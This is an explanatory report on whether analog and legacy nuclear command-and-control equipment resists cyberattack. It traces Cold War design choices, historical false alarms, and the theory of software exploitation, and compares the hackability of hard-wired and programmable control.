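# Cyber Vulnerability of Networked and Analog Command and Control Systems

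## What command and control systems do and how they can be attacked

Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment that decision-makers use to learn what is happening and give orders to forces or machines. For nuclear forces, this is usually called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and it consists of the warning sensors, command posts and links that connect a country's leaders to its nuclear weapons. The United States is now replacing much of its NC3 equipment. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The replacement has intensified a dispute about whether the old equipment is safer from hackers than the new equipment will be.

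Some officers think older systems are safer from cyberattack. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the land-based missiles, told CBS News in *Who's minding the nukes?* (2014) that the older systems provide "huge safety" on cyber issues. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron maintained a launch-message network that had just stopped using floppy disks, said in a 2019 interview reprinted in NukeWatch's *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system* that "it's the age that provides that security."

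The security researcher Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, argues that a component's age has no bearing on its resistance to cyberattack. Not all officers agree with Rossi either. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, told senators that NC3 was secure but that he had to get it out of "legacy modes of operation" to keep pace with the threat, as ExecutiveGov reported in *STRATCOM Commander Adm. Charles Richard* (2021). Herb Lin of Stanford University takes a middle position. He told The Record, in *Are America's nuclear systems so old they're un-hackable?*, that the current system is mostly robust, partly because very few people still know how to get at it, and that every added function creates new weaknesses by making the system more complex.

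### From satellite to launch crew

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs the American launch sequence from public documents and interviews with former officials. The sequence begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engine almost immediately after launch. Ground stations process the signal and send it to STRATCOM in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD in Colorado, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack.

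Crews must then assess what the satellites detect, most of which is harmless. Borja cites ground controllers' figures of about 8,000 infrared events a year, of which only about 200 are missile launches. Crews have less than five minutes to decide whether to report an event upward, so a first report may rest on satellites alone. Ground radars in places such as Alaska and Greenland can add a second reading about ten minutes after launch. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* explains that agreement between radar and infrared sensors makes a warning more credible because they work on different physical principles. The commander of NORAD also personally judges whether the warning is valid.

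Meanwhile, officers bring increasingly senior people into a secure conference, and eventually the president. In a sudden, massive attack, they would probably call the president at once. Advisers describe the threat and the strike options that planners have already prepared. Only the president can order a nuclear strike. To do so, he gives the command center a code from a card that he or a military aide carries. The code confirms his identity but does not unlock any weapons.

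The Pentagon center turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of roughly 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the message is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. Knight-Boyle estimates that the center could do all this in a minute. Launch crews would receive the message within seconds and compare its codes with those on a sealed card from a locked safe. Launching land-based missiles also depends on a vote among the five two-officer crews that share each squadron of 50 missiles. Submarines would be ready to fire about 15 minutes after the order.

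A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. If leaders wait for radars to detect the attack, they have less than 20 minutes to confer, decide and launch their own missiles. US policy allows the president to order a launch before the attacking missiles land, and the president could do so even before radars detect them.

The Department of Defense divides this work into five functions. Situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction take place in the half hour just described. Planning and force management continue all year, as staff write strike options, train crews and repair missiles. The system must also work during and after a nuclear attack. Because of this Cold War requirement, the United States keeps airborne command posts ready to take over from those on the ground.

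*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the standard for nuclear command and control systems as "always/never". Crews must always be able to carry out a launch order from the president, whatever the conditions, and a weapon must never launch or detonate by accident or without the president's authority.

The two demands conflict. Maintenance teams, for example, use pins and manual switches that physically prevent a missile from launching. Leaving these in place all the time would make an accidental launch less likely, but Borja points out that teams would then need minutes to hours to visit the scattered silos and undo them, so the missiles would not be ready when ordered. An attacker can target either demand, by blocking a genuine order or by forging a warning or a command. A claim that a system is "safe" therefore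 needs to specify which of the two failures it is safe from.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Computer security specialists describe three properties that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has altered or forged data or commands. Availability means that the system responds when its users need it.

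Chatham House's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communication* illustrates a loss of confidentiality with a 2018 US indictment of two members of a hacking group operating in China. According to the indictment, the group stole the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel and broke into companies that worked on satellite and radar technology, among other things. Such data could help an attacker find weaknesses in the sensors used for warning or impersonate somebody with access to a command system, though the data alone could not launch a weapon.

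The standard example of an availability failure is an accident on 23 October 2010, when all five launch control centers of one squadron in Wyoming lost contact with their 50 missiles for a little under an hour. One analysis traced the fault to a single badly seated circuit card, which blocked a communication line that the centers shared. Weinstein told CBS News that the loss was serious but not dangerous, because the missiles had other safeguards. Borja is less reassured, since the crews also lost their means of blocking a command from the backup launch aircraft, which weakened the "never" side of the system.

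Integrity failed in a 2015 test of new satellite communication terminals, when some emergency messages did not arrive and others arrived with corrupted content. A more alarming failure occurred on 3 June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused screens at a Strategic Air Command post to show incoming Soviet missiles, and commanders told bomber pilots to start their engines. Officers realised something was wrong because the number of missiles on the screen kept changing wildly, in no pattern that fit an attack.

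False data can look real. The Wyoming crews were lucky that their screens showed their missiles had dropped out of contact. In 1979, someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into a warning computer, and a watch officer telephoned William Perry, then a senior Pentagon official, to report 200 missiles on their way from the Soviet Union. The display was convincing because the tape was designed to look like a real attack. Perry doubted the report because no event in the world at the time would have led the Soviet Union to attack.

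The Record compares that episode with Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Officials there blamed and dismissed scientists, and the program had probably been running for a year before anyone found it. Data theft can go unnoticed for just as long, but it leaves the warning picture accurate. A loss of integrity is harder to notice because it corrupts the evidence operators would use to detect it, so they need an independent source to catch it.

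### Hacking and other kinds of attack

Hacking, in the narrow sense, means feeding data or instructions to a programmable machine so that it does something its owner did not intend. Jamming attacks availability by drowning a radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it out, and it requires no software flaw. Spoofing attacks integrity by sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. The main defence against spoofing is authentication, which checks that a message comes from its claimed sender. Launch crews do this by comparing codes. A physical attacker cuts a cable, bombs a command post or burns out its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy that a nuclear explosion gives off. An insider misuses legitimate access. To guard against this, the two officers in a launch capsule keep the launch key in a box with two locks, and each knows only one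 combination.

Analog equipment has no program to corrupt, so it cannot be hacked in this sense, but it is still vulnerable to all the other kinds of attack. An enemy can jam a plain analog radio, imitate its signal, tap the telephone line beside it or bribe the technician who maintains both.

The categories also overlap. An insider may unknowingly carry an infected disk into a secure room, and Chatham House warns against treating cyberattack as strictly separate from electronic and electromagnetic attack. Allison Bawden of the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, includes hostile states, non-state groups and compromised insiders among the possible attackers of nuclear weapon systems, and also counts innocent human error as a threat.

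A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in, take data out or alter parts. These points include disks, maintenance equipment and replacement parts as well as network connections. In 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Air Force had not followed certain procedures for guarding against sabotaged components in its warning-satellite program and in the terminals that had garbled messages in the 2015 test. Even the number of systems in NC3 is uncertain. In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service cited an estimate of 204 separate ground, space and airborne systems, and in the August update of the *Defense Primer* (2025) it cited an estimate of 250.

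A large attack surface gives an attacker more places to try, but a successful attack can still be hard to carry out. According to Chatham House, some experts doubt that anyone could hack NC3 at all, because an attacker would have to map a secret system, find a way in, disable the backups, test the malicious program, and revise it whenever the target's configuration changed. Borja takes the danger seriously but concedes that no published weakness would on its own let an outsider retarget and launch a missile.

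### Five meanings of "analog"

People who call an old command system "analog" may mean that it has any of five properties. A strictly analog device represents a quantity by a continuous physical one, such as a voltage or a pressure, without using numbers or a program. A hard-wired device has logic fixed by its physical construction, so changing the logic requires altering the hardware. Digital circuits can be hard-wired too. In a programmable device, by contrast, stored instructions set the behaviour and can be changed without altering the hardware. An isolated system has no connection to outside networks. An old, or legacy, system is still in use after its technology has become obsolete. A hardened system can withstand physical effects such as blast and electromagnetic pulse, but hardening does not protect it from hacking.

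The launch capsule that CBS News visited in Wyoming combined four of these properties. Its telephones were analog, and the crews complained that they could not hear each other on them. Its computers were old but digital, and read data from disks. None of the equipment was connected to the internet, and the bunker and its cables were hardened against a nuclear blast.

Weinstein said these computers were safe because they were old, but when the interviewer asked him to explain, he agreed that they were safe because they were not on the internet. Rossi gave much the same reason, saying "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address," the number that identifies a machine on an internet-type network. The Department of Defense likewise attributes the "minimal vulnerability" of legacy NC3 to its isolation from the global internet, and expects cyber risks to grow as systems move to internet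 protocols. Much of the case for old equipment therefore depends on its isolation. In Business Insider's *A hacker explains why US nukes controlled by ancient computers*, the security specialist Cris Thomas emphasized physical access instead, arguing that the lock on the computer's door matters more than the computer's age.

Three systems show that the properties can occur separately. The first is a mechanical overspeed trip that protects a steam turbine. A spring holds a weight on the spinning shaft, and if the shaft turns too fast, the weight moves outward and knocks a lever that shuts off the steam. The second is a 1970s computer on closed military lines, like the IBM machine that carried launch messages. The third is a modern command post that draws on many networked sources.

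| System | Analog | Hard-wired | Isolated | Old | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical overspeed trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Against electromagnetic pulse, but not blast |
| 1970s computer on closed lines | No | No, programmable | From outside networks | Yes | Depends on the site |
| Modern networked command post | No | No, programmable | No | No | Depends on the site |

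The officers and their critics disagree mostly about the machine in the middle row, which is digital and programmable. Anyone who can reach it can in principle change its instructions, as with the modern post.

The modern command post is open to more people. The US Air Force, for instance, merges air-defence radar feeds from across North America in a system that runs on a commercial cloud platform called Cloud One. Hackers got into Cloud One in early 2026. A person familiar with the breach told the Associated Press that it was a minor nuisance and touched no mission-critical or classified systems (*Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). Reuters could not establish who the intruders were or whether they had taken any data (*Hackers breach Air Force Cloud One platform, prompting Cyber Command investigation*, reposted by Head Topics).

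Civilian engineers face the same choice. On a power grid, the relay that disconnects a faulty line can be an electromechanical switch or a small networked computer. Railways use levers, electrical relays or software to keep signallers from giving two trains conflicting routes. Nuclear reactor designers must decide whether emergency shutdown will depend on hard-wired circuits, software or both.

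## Why Cold War nuclear command systems were built the way they were

American designers in the 1950s and 1960s mainly feared that Soviet nuclear weapons would destroy the command system before anyone could use it. They also feared that somebody would set off an American weapon by accident or without permission. The system included computers early on, but officials did not begin to worry seriously about hackers until the late 1960s, when much of it was already in place.

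### Surviving blast and electromagnetic pulse

Until the late 1950s, the United States planned to send orders to its nuclear bomber bases over commercial telephone networks and long-range radio, as Larsen (2019) explains in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. In 1960, a Pentagon study group described American command and control as "fragmented, inelastic, fragile, and highly vulnerable to a surprise nuclear attack." Burr (2012) quotes that verdict in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive.

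The system was still fragile two decades later. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications* (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard, 1981), a Congressional Budget Office study, lists its main fixed sites as 13 warning radar sites, three national command centers, 15 command posts for the commanders of nuclear forces, and eight large radio transmitters for reaching submarines and missile crews. That made 39 targets for a Soviet arsenal of thousands of nuclear weapons. Soviet missiles had also become accurate enough to destroy almost any fixed site, and the Pentagon had concentrated more functions in fewer places to save money.

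A nuclear weapon can also damage electronics far beyond the reach of its blast. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of atoms in the air, and these electrons produce a short, intense radio wave called an electromagnetic pulse. Antennas, power lines and long cables pick up energy from the pulse and carry it into connected equipment. An ordinary radio signal might produce a thousandth of a volt in an antenna, while a pulse might produce thousands of volts, according to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*. The voltage rises about a hundred times faster than in a lightning strike, so ordinary lightning protection may react too slowly. A burst at high altitude can affect electronics hundreds of kilometers away. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometers above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away.

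Digital circuits are especially sensitive because they run on very low voltages. A sharp pulse can disrupt them or burn out their components. In laboratory tests, vacuum tubes, which electronics used before transistors, could withstand many times more than semiconductors could, and electric motors were tougher still. Hamre and colleagues warned that because of the shift to digital electronics, a pulse could disrupt far more of the command system in 1981 than it could have 20 years earlier, although experts disagreed about how bad the disruption would be.

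This is the best technical argument for old electronics, but engineers first used tubes because they were the standard technology of the time. While the United States was still testing weapons in the atmosphere, nobody considered what would happen when transistors replaced tubes.

Engineers can protect newer electronics by enclosing them in metal and fitting filters and surge arresters where cables enter. By 1981, the Pentagon had done this for only a small fraction of the command system, mostly the newer equipment. Older installations generally had no such protection.

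Nuclear explosions also disturb the upper atmosphere. High-frequency radio signals reach beyond the horizon by bouncing off a layer of charged particles there, and an explosion could black them out for hours. Low-frequency signals can follow the ground instead, and very low frequencies also penetrate a short distance into seawater, where submarines can receive them. These signals carry data slowly, but launch orders are short. In the 1980s, the Air Force began installing the low-frequency Ground Wave Emergency Network to carry emergency messages to bomber bases and launch control centers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

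### Reaching the forces after headquarters are lost

In 1978, the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, concluded that if an attack caught the president in Washington, he could command the forces until it killed him or try to escape, but not both. Other secret studies that Burr describes warned that high-altitude explosions could paralyse communications and cut the warning time to as little as seven minutes.

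The main remedy was to have several ways to send the same order. Harvey (2019), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, describes the rule that the president should have at least two physically different links to the forces, both able to survive an attack. Larsen traces an emergency communications network for this purpose to a 1958 law. But the Air Force and Navy built incompatible systems that could reach only their own forces. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had dedicated telephone circuits to its bases, but these still depended on the national telephone network.

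From 1961, the command also kept an aircraft over the central United States at all times, in a mission called Looking Glass. A general on board could send out the president's orders. The Navy kept radio relay aircraft over the Atlantic to reach its submarines. Most other nuclear commanders had command aircraft too, but kept them on the ground to save money.

Aircraft have to land eventually, and Hamre and colleagues doubted that suitable runways and maintenance equipment would survive a nuclear exchange. One of their options was to put command posts in trucks that would move secretly and at random. They also noted that sophisticated equipment would give leaders more control in the first hours of a war but would probably fail sooner, because it would add weak points and need more maintenance.

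The United States also put radio transmitters on rockets so that launch orders could reach its forces even if every transmitter on the ground was destroyed. With the Emergency Rocket Communications System, in service from 1963 to 1991, a crew could record an order and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the order across a huge area from high above the Earth.

Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack on their command system, so they built Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. By most accounts, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for signs that the leadership was dead. If sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the crew lost contact with the high command, the crew could launch command rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers considered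 a version with no crew but did not put it into service.

Burr calls Perimeter "Doomsday-machine-like" and considers it dangerous. Arguably, it also made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. That argument depends on the crew and sensors making no mistakes, since a false reading during a crisis could start the war the system was supposed to deter. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, recalls the line from the film *Dr. Strangelove* that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly deter Americans who did not know about it, though it may have reassured Soviet leaders.

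### Baran's case for a network

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the Air Force, thought the layout of the telephone network was a large part of the problem. In an interview republished as *Oral-History* (2024), he described AT&T's long-distance network as a "very highly centralized analog telephone system" and recalled that it carried essentially all the nation's military communications. RAND's computer simulations showed that missiles aimed at air bases would break the network apart even if none were aimed at the network itself. Most of the lines and stations would survive, but the attack would destroy a few switching centers that the rest depended on.

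In *On Distributed Communications*, Baran (1964) proposed distributed networks as an alternative to centralised ones. In a centralised network, every station connects to one hub, so an enemy can cut them all off from one another by destroying it. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbours, and messages can take any surviving route. Baran simulated a square grid of 324 stations, destroyed stations at random, and measured the fraction of the original stations that remained in the largest connected group.

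The result depended on how many links the network had. Baran assigned a value of one to a network with the fewest links that could connect all the stations, two to a network with twice as many links, and so on. At a value of one, the network broke apart under a light attack. At three or four, nearly all the surviving stations could still communicate after about half had been lost, and adding more links helped little. Beyond a certain level of damage, however, the network collapsed quickly.

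Baran also calculated how many weapons an enemy would need to cut a network in two by destroying 32 links. If each weapon has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, the enemy needs 288 weapons, or nine per link, to have more than a 90 percent chance of success. The chance that all nine weapons miss a given link is 1 in 512, so the chance of cutting all 32 links is (511/512)³², or about 94 percent. With eight weapons per link, that chance falls to about 88 percent.

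The network had to be digital for this to work. Messages would pass through many stations, and an analog signal picks up noise at each one, which is amplified along with the signal. A digital station only has to distinguish ones from zeros to send out a clean copy. *A Briefing on the Distributed Adaptive Message-Block Network* (Baran, 1965) described how the stations would divide every message into blocks of 1,024 bits, each labelled with its destination. A station would send each block along the best link and immediately try another if that one was busy or destroyed. In a simulation of 49 stations that started with no information about one another's locations, all of them were routing messages efficiently within a second.

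The ninth volume of Baran's study dealt with security, secrecy and tampering, according to a list of contents that Young (1996) posted to an internet mailing list. The 1965 briefing proposed several layers of encryption. Blocks of one call would travel by different routes, so someone tapping a single line would probably miss some, and decoding each part would require all the earlier text.

Baran's measure of survival counted every undamaged, connected station as a survivor, even one that an enemy might secretly control. Nobody built his network, but the same method of sending messages in blocks became the basis of the internet. Later researchers extended his comparison of networks to include those with a few heavily connected hubs.

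### Preventing unauthorised and accidental use

By 1960, the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Visiting inspectors saw an armed aircraft on a runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only visible sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

President Kennedy responded in 1962 with an order titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO," which Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160* reproduces. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The first ones were mechanical combination locks. Some later versions required two people who each knew half the code, and electronic versions accepted longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also buried the lock inside the weapon so that a thief could not easily bypass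 it.

Some American generals took Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons as a sign that he distrusted them. According to *When your security is too secure*, a message on a cryptography mailing list, the original concern was that host countries might take the weapons or that enemy troops might overrun the bases. The designers therefore expected an attacker to have physical possession of the weapon. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) records that specialists at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, simulated such adversaries from 1961. The new locks spread slowly, and in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical ones.

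Accidents required a different kind of protection. Early crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it only shortly before use. The military stopped doing this because it wanted weapons ready for immediate use. Plummer and Greenwood's *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* reports 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion. In 1961, a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two bombs. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in a deliberate drop.

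Designers had relied on guesses about what would happen in an accident, such as that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit. But fire can also char insulation and connect wires that should be separate, so nobody could predict whether power would reach the detonators. From the 1970s, Sandia's engineers used a new approach based on three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

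Designers began by isolating the parts needed for a nuclear explosion behind a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The openings in the barrier contain strong links, which are rugged switches that block energy in a crash or fire. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares the arrangement in a missile warhead to a vault with two doors.

Under the principle of incompatibility, each strong link opens only when it receives a unique signal, a sequence that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate. The signal often has 24 steps, each of one of two types, which gives 2²⁴, or about 17 million, possible sequences. In most designs, one wrong step locks the mechanism. Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992) caution in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* that damaged equipment does not produce every sequence with equal probability. A short circuit might, for instance, send the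 same pulse repeatedly. The engineers therefore chose patterns that such faults would be even less likely to produce than pure chance.

No barrier can survive unlimited heat, so the weapon also contains weak links, which are parts it needs in order to explode and that fail early in a fire. A common example is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators. It contains material with a relatively low melting point, and designers try to put it beside the strong link so that both heat up together. The capacitor should then fail before the strong link does, leaving the weapon inoperable.

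American weapons typically use two strong links. If each fails in fewer than one accident in a thousand, both should fail in fewer than one in a million, but only if the failures are independent. Designers use two different mechanisms to reduce the chance that one cause will defeat both. Plummer and Greenwood concede that limited space has sometimes prevented designers from making the links fully independent.

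Strong links have remained mechanical, with the correct pattern typically cut into steel teeth. Plummer and Greenwood say this is because mechanical devices behave predictably. The pattern is usually fixed and unclassified, so it offers no secrecy against a deliberate attacker, and the permissive action link provides that protection instead.

### Early computers and the false alarms

In 1958, the Air Force began operating SAGE, an air-defence system that sent radar data over telephone lines to large digital computers, which helped officers direct fighter aircraft. Living Internet's *Paul Baran Invents Packet Switching* describes it as one of the first wide-area computer networks. Each computer contained tens of thousands of vacuum tubes, so SAGE was a tube-based system that was also digital, programmable and networked.

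Strategic Air Command was meanwhile developing its own computerised control system, 465L. Air Force historian Berger's *USAF Strategic Command and Control Systems, 1958-1963* (1964) discusses the problem of 465L's survivability and its role as a "peacetime system," then describes a separate system for use after an attack. The launch-message network whose age Lieutenant Colonel Rossi praised grew out of 465L, so it was computerised from the start.

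In the 1960s, the Pentagon created the World-Wide Military Command and Control System, which joined warning sensors, command posts and communications around the world. The Pentagon later bought standard computers for many of the sites. The system grew so large that Pearson (2000), in *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*, thought a single book could not cover it fully.

NORAD's computers produced false alarms in 1979 and 1980. On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack from a training tape appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. In response, NORAD built a separate test facility so that its staff would no longer run tests on the computers that handled real warnings.

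The false alarm of 3 June 1980 began with a faulty chip in NORAD's equipment, which constantly sent test messages to other command posts to confirm that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning but gave the number of missiles as zero. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The equipment did not check the messages well enough to catch the error, and the false warning appeared again three days later. Engineers replaced the faulty part, changed the test messages and added error checks.

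No attacker was involved in either case. The false data came from inside closed military systems, so isolation from outside networks offered no protection. Officers recognised both errors by consulting sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. Hamre and colleagues pointed out that the officers had very little time to do so. A missile from a submarine might land within 15 minutes, and every minute officers spent questioning the data left the president less time to decide.

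### From the Ware report to WarGames

By the late 1960s, the Pentagon wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, often from distant terminals. Sharing saved money because computers were expensive, but it meant that a user might reach someone else's secrets. The Defense Science Board asked a group under Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, to study the problem.

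The group's 1970 report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, concluded that the technology of the day could not secure a computer open to users without clearances. Software might contain unknown flaws, and testers could not prove that they had found them all. The group recommended combining technical safeguards with locked rooms, vetted staff, protected communication lines and strict procedures. The report dealt mainly with the theft of classified information, which is a different problem from forged missile launch orders, but anyone who could exploit software flaws to read data might also be able to change it.

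President Reagan saw the film *WarGames* in June 1983 and asked his advisers whether its plot could really happen. In the film, whose writers had consulted Ware, a teenager looking for computer games breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) write in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that the film inspired Reagan to order a major review of digital weaknesses in nuclear command. Lindsay says only that it "allegedly" prompted the order.

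Reagan signed the resulting directive, NSDD-145, in September 1984. It warned that foreign nations were already using technology extensively to exploit electronic systems, and it gave the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, a leading role in protecting sensitive government computers and communications. The directive covered far more than nuclear weapons. Congress later limited the agency's power over civilian computers, partly because many members did not want a military intelligence agency in charge of those computers.

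The United States also considered carrying out such attacks. Lindsay describes a secret Cold War program called Canopy Wing, which combined electronic warfare with information operations to weaken Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Warsaw Pact officials learned about it from spies and were badly frightened.

### Did designers choose analog equipment to resist hackers?

Designers of Cold War nuclear command systems mostly did not choose analog equipment for its security. Analog telephones carried military messages because the national telephone system was analog when the armed forces began to rely on it. Baran, who thought harder than most about attacks on that system, wanted to replace it with a digital one. The Air Force had begun bringing in computers years before that, and more than a decade before the Ware report.

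The concerns officials recorded at the time fit this explanation. In 1981, Hamre and colleagues listed the command system's vulnerabilities as direct attack, sabotage, short response times, the side effects of nuclear explosions and jamming, but did not include hacking. Sandia had simulated attempts to break into weapons since 1961, but Stevens dates the start of its computer code security program to 1983.

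Parts of the record give limited support to the claim that designers chose analog hardware to keep out hackers. The Ware group doubted that software could stop intruders, which was a good reason to keep important computers behind locked doors and off shared lines, but digital computers can be isolated this way too. Strong links are a better example because Sandia deliberately kept them mechanical, and a remote hacker cannot reprogram a mechanical part. However, the engineers chose mechanical parts to make the weapon predictable in a fire or crash. Permissive action links were meant to stop hostile people, and the early ones were mechanical, but the expected intruder was standing next to the bomb. Later designers moved to electronic locks because they could do more.

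Much of the old equipment stayed in service because nobody replaced it during what Larsen describes as more than 20 years of neglect after the Cold War. Harvey found in 2019 that the basic design had hardly changed since the 1970s, although its electronics ranged from 1960s to modern technology. Over those decades, hacking became a common threat, and officers began to defend the surviving machines as safe because they were old.

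## Analog, hard-wired and programmable control compared

Some parts of old equipment have no program for an attacker to corrupt, so the officers who call it unhackable are partly right. But those parts can still respond to a false command or a false reading, and the best defence against false commands usually needs a computer.

### How input can act as a program

The security researcher Thomas Dullien argues in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* that the distinction between a program and its input depends on the observer. Most people think of a program as something the owner installs, and of input, such as a password or a radar report, as harmless data that the program reads. But every input moves the machine from one state to another, so choosing a series of inputs is a form of programming. This is normally harmless because the inputs lead only to states the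 designer planned.

A flaw in how a program handles input can remove that limit. Suppose a programmer reserves enough memory for a name of 20 letters but forgets to reject longer names. If someone enters 30 letters, the last ten overwrite whatever the computer stored next to the name, perhaps the address of another piece of data. The machine is now in what Dullien calls a weird state, one that the design does not include.

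The program usually keeps running. It applies its ordinary instructions to data they weren't designed for, and the attacker can steer the results by choosing what to send next. Dullien calls this accidental computer a weird machine. The attacker's inputs serve as its instructions, and an exploit is a program written in them that breaks one of the original system's security rules. According to *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation* (2019), Sergey Bratus introduced the idea, and researchers have since found weird machines in unlikely places, including a standard format for program files and the interrupt-handling routines of small embedded chips.

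Dullien demonstrates the idea with a program small enough to analyse completely. It stores up to 5,000 passwords, each paired with a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the program returns its secret and then deletes the pair. Each password is a 32-bit number, with about 4.3 billion possible values, so an attacker who makes *n* guesses should have no more than about *n* chances in 4.3 billion of getting a particular secret. Dullien represents a flaw by letting the attacker change a single bit of memory, once.

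One version of the program stores the memory address of the next pair beside each pair. The attacker stores a few pairs, waits for the defender to store one, and then changes one bit of an address so that it points one cell too far along. The program then reads memory one cell out of alignment and treats one of the attacker's own secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that secret, the program deletes the misaligned pair and, in doing so, overwrites the defender's password with a memory address that the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that address as a password and receives the defender's secret, even though the program has followed its own instructions in their proper order throughout.

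The other version keeps all the pairs in one long row and searches it from the beginning each time. This is slower, but the row contains no addresses to corrupt. Dullien proves that an attacker who changes one bit in the row gains no more than they would from about 10,000 extra ordinary requests, a negligible advantage against 4.3 billion possible passwords.

The proof shows that some software can withstand even a powerful attacker, but it covers only a 45-line program and one kind of corruption. Dullien thinks most real programs with such flaws are exploitable if the attacker has enough time to prepare, and he lists several flaws that many specialists wrongly dismissed as harmless. Complexity helps the attacker because every extra feature of a program may become another instruction for the weird machine. This supports Herb Lin's statement to The Record that added functions make systems less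 secure.

### Counting the states

An attacker can do much less to a device whose construction fixes its behaviour. For example, a hypothetical safety circuit might have ten relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. Each relay has two positions, so the circuit has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, states. An engineer who tests one state per second would finish in about 17 minutes. If some relays hold their position after the current stops, the order of events may also matter, and the engineer may want to test every change from one state to another. Testing all 1.05 million or so changes at the same rate would take about 12 days.

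One kilobyte of computer memory, enough for a long paragraph of text, contains 8,192 bits. It has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer testing a billion states per second since the beginning of the universe would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

This comparison makes software look worse than it is. A working program can reach only a small fraction of the states its memory could hold, and engineers can sometimes prove a fact about all the reachable states without testing each one. A large number of states is also not a flaw in itself. The row of pairs in Dullien's safe program takes up 320,000 bits, so it has far more possible states than a kilobyte, yet the program resists the attack. Even a ten-relay circuit may have a dangerous state that its designer overlooked.

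How each system behaves after a fault matters more. A fault in the relay circuit can only put it into one of 1,024 states, and the engineer can know what the circuit does in each. A fault in a program may let it reach states that nobody has examined, and Dullien considers it very difficult even to count them.

Relays are digital, since each is either open or closed, so the circuit has this advantage because it is hard-wired. Analog devices have a different advantage, which is that most of them respond smoothly. A voltage or pressure can take any value within a range, so nobody can test every value, but if a pressure gauge reads correctly at 10 and 11 units, it will almost certainly read correctly at 10.5. Software can't be relied on in this way, because changing one bit can completely change what a program does.

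### A speed limit in software and in steel

Suppose a steam turbine normally turns at 3,000 revolutions per minute and must shut down at 3,300. In a programmable system, a sensor counts the teeth of a wheel on the shaft as they pass. A controller calculates the speed from this count and signals a valve to cut off the steam if the speed reaches the limit stored in its memory.

An attacker who takes over this controller can raise the limit to 9,000, replace the measured speed with a constant 3,000, or block the signal to the valve. The operators' screens may show a normal speed until the turbine breaks apart if they take their data from the same controller.

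The mechanical overspeed trip relies instead on a spring and weight on the turbine's shaft. The force needed to hold the weight in place grows with the square of the speed, so at 3,300 revolutions per minute it is 1.21 times what it is at 3,000. Engineers choose a spring that gives way at that point. The limit depends on the spring's stiffness and the weight's mass and position, none of which can be changed by a message. An attacker who controlled every computer in the plant would still need physical access to the turbine to disable the trip.

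The trip has its own weaknesses. Dirt or rust can jam it, and the most realistic way to test it is to run the turbine too fast. It responds only to speed, so it offers no protection if a bearing overheats. It works only if the software cannot hold open the steam valve it closes. An attacker who controls the software can still shut the turbine down and cut its power output as often as he likes, because the trip only prevents overspeed.

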